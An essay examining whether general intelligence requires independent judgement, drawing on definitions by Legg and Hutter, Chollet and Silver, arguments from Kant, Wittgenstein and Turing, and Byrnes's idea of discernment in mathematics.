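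Experiments on machines can show that a certain kind of learning is possible, but only research on people can show whether they learn that way. A language model has read millions of human judgements about what makes an argument good, so it may have absorbed standards that a child would have to develop in another way. Even if the model judges well, children may not learn to judge by similar means. And if it collapses after training on its own answers, a person who thinks alone may not do the same, since she has feelings, a body and a lifetime of other experience to draw on.

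## Whether general intelligence must include judgement of one's own

A person can be independent in three ways. She can learn with no teacher present, evaluate what she did without an outside verdict, and choose her own goals. A teenager who practises parking alone has no teacher, but her car's sensor still beeps if she gets too close to a wall. When she takes a bend too late and gets no outside verdict, she has to decide for herself that the turn was bad. If she then asks whether saving two minutes is worth the risk, she is choosing what to aim at.

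Learning without a teacher, judging one's own work and choosing one's own goals are different kinds of independence, and a person or machine can have one without the others. AlphaZero learned chess without a teacher, but its designers set the goal and the rules determined the result of every game. A defence lawyer can tell that her speech is weak before any court hears it, although her client chose the goal. A boy may decide to become a singer against all advice and never notice that he sings flat. An argument that general intelligence requires one kind of independence may therefore not show that it requires the other two.

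### What definitions of intelligence ask for

After comparing dozens of earlier definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formula, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

where μ is an environment and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, which cannot exceed 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The sum runs over all the environments that a program can describe and that keep to the limit on reward.

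Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.5. A generalist that earned 0.6 in all three would score 0.525.

Legg and Hutter have the environment supply the reward because an agent has to find out what its goal is, and explaining the goal in words would assume that it understands language. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if she is right. Without the prize, she could still see how the coins landed, but she would not know that her guess was supposed to match the number of heads. The formula therefore does not require evaluation without verdicts or self-chosen ends. It also does not require learning without a teacher, since a teacher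 can be part of the environment.

The formula does favour judgement indirectly. Some environments give all their reward at the end of a long task, when it is too late to learn from it. To do well in these environments, an agent has to recognise promising steps from what it observes and from general assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations.

Legg and Hutter also separate good judgement from good results. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and gives the player one each time she says yes, but will shoot her if she says yes to the thirteenth. Yes is still the intelligent answer, given what she knows, and a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. Averaging over many environments reduces the effect of such luck, though *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that nobody can apply the full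 measure directly to real agents.

John McCarthy's definition, which Sutton prefers, also leaves open where goals and verdicts come from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. This definition allows a learner to need feedback, but needing a lot of it counts against her. If two equally inexperienced drivers reach the same standard on the same roads, one after 5 corrections and the other after 500, the driver who needed 5 is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

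*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The agent it describes can learn by trial and error without a teacher, but not without reward. According to the paper, learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way. In one example, an agent receives a reward for every round pebble it collects. It might learn to navigate, found a company and persuade people to help, choosing all these intermediate goals itself, but it would have no reason to ask whether pebbles are worth collecting. Glukhov denies that reward maximisation can explain knowledge, language or imitation, but even if it can, that doesn't support the idea that intelligence requires evaluation without a supplied reward.

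Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that general intelligence requires reward from the start of training. They think that a model which first learns to predict human text picks up superficial patterns that later limit its reasoning. They tested this by training programs to play Go on a small board. A program that learned only from reward won every game against one that had only imitated expert players. Against programs that had imitated first and then learned from reward, it won 66 or 92 per cent of its games, depending on how closely the researchers made those programs stick to the play they had learned by imitation.

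The researchers accept that without this restriction, and with unlimited training, both methods could lead to equally good play. The restriction may therefore have caused much of the harm. They also compared ways of training a small language model to find perpendicular vectors. A model trained on example answers and then on reward solved 80 per cent of new problems, while one trained only on reward solved 93 per cent. These results favour learning with fewer examples from a teacher. But they make an external verdict more important, because the reward still depended on the rules of Go or an answer key.

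The most demanding view is the enactive one, which holds that a living thing's standards are its own. Rafiee and Sutton argue that this matters for intelligence because any two situations resemble each other in countless ways, and an agent's goals and needs determine which resemblances are relevant. A wet road may look more like a dry road than an icy one, but a driver who needs to stay on it will care more about grip than how the road looks.

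Yet an ambulance driver also pays attention to how well her tyres grip the road, although a dispatcher chose her destination. The argument shows that an agent needs some goal, but not that the goal must come from the agent. If it had to, people might not count as generally intelligent either, since evolution supplied many of their basic goals.

| Definition or theory | Must it learn without a teacher? | Must it evaluate without a supplied verdict? | Must it choose its own ends? |
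|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No | No, but it helps where reward comes late | No |
| McCarthy | No | No | No |
| Chollet | No, but needing less teaching counts in its favour | No, but needing fewer verdicts counts in its favour | No |
| Silver and colleagues | No, but it should be able to learn by trial and error | No, reward is essential | Only intermediate ones |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, when it first learns to reason | No, reward is essential | No |
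| Enactive view | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, its standards must arise from its own needs |

Independent judgement may still be essential to intelligence, even though most of these definitions leave it out. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, notes that researchers have no widely accepted definition, and *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) expresses doubt that one could satisfy every discipline. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of this kind can be more or less satisfactory but not simply right or wrong. One test is whether it stays close enough to ordinary usage. The Cambridge Dictionary definition that Chen quotes includes the ability "to form judgments and opinions based on reason". Alfred Binet, who helped devise the first modern intelligence test, went further in 1905 and called judgement the fundamental faculty. A definition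 that gave judgement no role would therefore need a good reason.

### The regress of rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguished between knowing a rule and judging whether a case falls under it. A learner driver who knows she has to slow down for sharp bends must still decide whether a particular bend is sharp. Her father might add that a bend is sharp if she can't see where it ends, but then she must decide whether a glimpse of road through a hedge counts as seeing the end. Applying each further rule also takes judgement, so rules can't entirely replace it. Kant thought that a doctor or a judge could know many excellent rules and still misapply them. He called judgement a talent that people can practise but can't be taught.

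Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a similar example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil has learned to continue a series by adding 2, but after 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008. Telling him to go on in the same way won't help, because he thinks he already is. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule other than interpreting it by means of another rule.

Something must therefore end the regress, but it could be a habit that other people trained. A neural network, for example, can recognise cats without consulting a definition, even though people labelled all the pictures it learned from. Kant's argument is also about how a person applies a rule, not how well she can assess her own use of it.

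The argument does show that a corrector can't do all the judging. If the father says "too late", his daughter has to work out whether he means the braking or the steering, and what "earlier" would mean on the next bend. She needs some judgement to use his verdict, but she may have developed that judgement with the help of earlier verdicts. Kant himself thought that examples sharpen judgement, and compared them to the frames in which small children learn to walk.

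### Turing on initiative

Alan Turing argued in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* that an infant's mind must acquire both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. The extreme case of discipline is a universal machine, which carries out whatever instructions it receives. Turing thought discipline alone could not produce intelligence, and he defined initiative as whatever else intelligence requires. By that definition, initiative is necessary as long as intelligence requires more than discipline, so we learn little from the claim until we know what initiative consists of.

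Turing thought a typical problem requiring initiative was to find a number with a given property. This includes finding a program that does a certain calculation fast enough, because every program can be given a number. The solver has a goal and a way to test each candidate, but needs initiative because no teacher has given her a method for finding one that passes. This kind of initiative doesn't require her to choose the goal or to judge an answer she can't test.

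Turing also did not think that people acquire initiative alone. He wrote that an isolated person develops no intellectual power, and that people need to absorb the techniques of others for their first twenty years or so. After that, someone may make a few discoveries and pass them on. He concluded that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques. Turing considered initiative essential to intelligence, but his account counts against the idea that each person must develop it without help.

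### Discernment in mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest example of people judging their own ideas without being told which are right. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. AlphaZero and AI systems that write formal proofs can also improve without new data, but they rely on a program to check each game or proof, whereas people built modern mathematics before such programs existed.

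Byrnes attributes this to discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. He took the word from the blogger JonahS, who argues that it differs from quickness. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck described himself as slow and clumsy compared with his colleagues, but he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of the subject.

Discernment is one part of a process of generation, selection and accumulation. In evolution, organisms vary, the ones that work better survive, and later variation builds on the survivors. Similarly, a mathematician thinks of many ideas, rejects those that don't make sense and builds on the rest. If she realises that an old belief was wrong, she can drop it permanently.

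When Byrnes wrote this, he thought publicly available AI models could not do all three to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one session did not permanently change what they knew. He warned that this might soon be out of date. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, he still held that language models get their power mainly from imitation, while brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning.

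Even imperfect judgement can help a person select better ideas without outside feedback. Suppose a mathematician has ten ideas, three of which are sound, and judges each one correctly 80 per cent of the time. On average she will accept 2.4 sound ideas and 1.4 unsound ones, so sound ideas make up 63 per cent of those she keeps, compared with 30 per cent of those she started with.

Building a theory from many ideas is harder. If a theory depends on ten ideas that have each passed her test, the chance that all ten are sound is about 1 per cent. If every idea had to pass three independent tests of the same quality, the chance would rise to about 70 per cent. A person who rechecks her own work tends to repeat her mistakes, so she is more likely to get independent tests from other people.

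This makes the example of the locked building less clear. The group receives no verdict from outside, but its members can criticise each other, and they studied with teachers for years before they went in. Byrnes claims that discernment can improve without ground truth, meaning an independent way to establish who is right, and that people who think about mathematics for a long time get better at recognising which ideas are plausible and important. That is probably true, and autonomous judgement requires such improvement. But working mathematicians also have colleagues, referees and textbooks, so their progress doesn't show how far one person's discernment could improve alone.

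### When whatever seems right is right

Wittgenstein raised a deeper objection to private standards. He imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. Only the man's own impression determines whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concluded that it makes no sense to talk about "right" here. The man also cannot check one impression by consulting another that depends on it. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. A language model has much the same problem when its training rewards answers that agree with its other answers.

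This is a serious problem for a learner whose impressions nothing could contradict, but few learners are in that position. A driver may feel that she is taking a bend well until the car drifts across the line. A mathematician may be certain of a theorem until she finds a counterexample. Nobody tells either of them that she is wrong, so each has to notice the conflict herself and decide which belief to give up. The objection therefore rules out self-evaluation that nothing could contradict, but not all evaluation without an outside verdict.

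In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke interpreted Wittgenstein as showing that nothing about a person considered in isolation determines which rule she is following. We say that she is adding, rather than following another rule that has matched addition so far, because her answers agree with the answers we would give. On this account, a standard of correctness depends on a community, even when a person applies it alone.

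That is plausible for grammar, where other people's usage sets the standard. Agreement is less reliable in mathematics. In 1946 Francesco Severi claimed that a surface defined by an equation of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Fifty years later, Wolf Barth constructed such a surface with 65. Severi's number would have been wrong even if every mathematician had accepted it. Kripke did not claim that agreement makes an answer true, but the case shows that a whole community can be in the position of the man with the diary if its members all rely on the same impression.

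A community can correct its mistakes only if some of its members can see what the others have missed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and other mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Heawood had learned his mathematics from other people, but nobody had told him that this proof was wrong. Correction by a community therefore cannot replace individual judgement, because it depends on the judgement of those who find the errors.

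But this does not mean that every individual must acquire judgement alone. Loukides (2016), in *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, argues that people learn surprisingly little without supervision, and says he can't imagine a child developing higher mathematics without a teacher. The best counterexample is probably Srinivasa Ramanujan, who taught himself much of his mathematics in India before he came to Cambridge. He had no expert teacher for much of this time, but he relied heavily on a book that gave him thousands of correct theorems, most with little or no proof. His discoveries were extraordinary, but some of his early claims about prime numbers were false, as G. H. Hardy pointed out.

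The first mathematicians had no such book. If people could learn to judge only from someone who already judged well, nobody could have been the first to judge well. Humans as a group must therefore have developed some of their standards without a competent teacher, as the deaf pupils in Managua did when they created a language. Humans could still learn from consequences, evolved signals and each other. Humanity's lack of a teacher does not imply that every intelligent person must be able to do without one.

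### Fields without ground truth

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof works. Byrnes imagines a critic who argues that moral philosophy, economics, law and military strategy have no such test, and that these fields have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. The critic concludes that people don't really have discernment, and that they make progress only when they can see from results who is right, as when outdated strategies lose battles or badly run companies go bankrupt.

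Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it far too strong. He distinguishes judging ideas by new evidence from judging them by discernment. Evolution uses only new evidence, so it works only where an enormous amount of trial and error is possible. Most human progress combines the two, because someone has to decide which experiment is worth doing, how to carry it out and what the result means. He observes that some scientists have made far more progress than others with the same amount of measurement, and that the data needed to answer a question are often already in published papers, but nobody has analysed them properly.

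This is a good answer to the claim that evidence alone is enough, but it is less convincing for fields where evidence is rare. We know that some scientists have better discernment because later results proved them right. Without such results, it is hard to tell good discernment from mere confidence, as the research on political experts showed.

Even so, people can sometimes recognise errors in these fields. In a three-page paper in 1963, Edmund Gettier persuaded most philosophers that a person can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. A common example is someone who forms a true belief about the time by looking at a stopped clock that happens to be right. Philosophers needed no experiment to see the problem, although they still disagree about what knowledge is. Discernment may therefore be more useful for exposing a bad answer than for establishing a good one. The philosophers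 could in principle share a mistaken intuition, and they have no equivalent of Barth's surface to expose it.

### A learner who always had a mentor

Suppose an expert has commented on everything a driver does since her first lesson, and the comments have always been right, so she has never had to learn without a teacher. If the comments stop one day and she still drives well on unfamiliar roads, she has judgement, even though she acquired it with constant help. If she can't drive at all without them, the skill seems to have belonged mostly to the expert.

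In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation of limited length. It could talk like a person, but Block thought the only intelligence it showed would be that of its programmers.

The necessity claim therefore holds only as a claim about having judgement. A generally intelligent agent must be able to assess at least some of its own actions and ideas when no verdict is available. It will face situations that nobody has judged before. Some verdicts will come too late to help, as in an environment that gives reward only at the end, and others will need interpreting. A system that could act well only while someone else evaluated each step would not be competent at a wide range of things.

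None of the arguments shows that an agent must acquire this judgement without help. Kant recommended examples, Turing thought people needed twenty years among other people, and the mathematicians in the locked building had all been to school. A system that needs labels only while it learns may therefore end up with judgement of its own, but one that still needs them to act well lacks something that general intelligence requires.

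It is less clear whether the agent must also keep improving its judgement. Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost the ability to form lasting memories of new facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still improve at some motor skills, but he could hardly build on anything he had worked out the day before. Yet he scored above average on an intelligence test, and it would be odd to say that he no longer had general intelligence. The accumulation that Byrnes describes seems necessary for going beyond what any available teacher knows. A person can be generally intelligent without doing that, but a machine meant to do original research would have to.

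The case for requiring an intelligent agent to choose its own ultimate goals is the weakest, since a lawyer is no less intelligent for serving her client, nor a driver for following a dispatcher. But goals from other people are usually vague, so an agent needs judgement to work out what they require. Someone who has promised to drive safely, for example, still has to decide how large a gap is safe enough, and what to do when braking for a dog would endanger the car behind.
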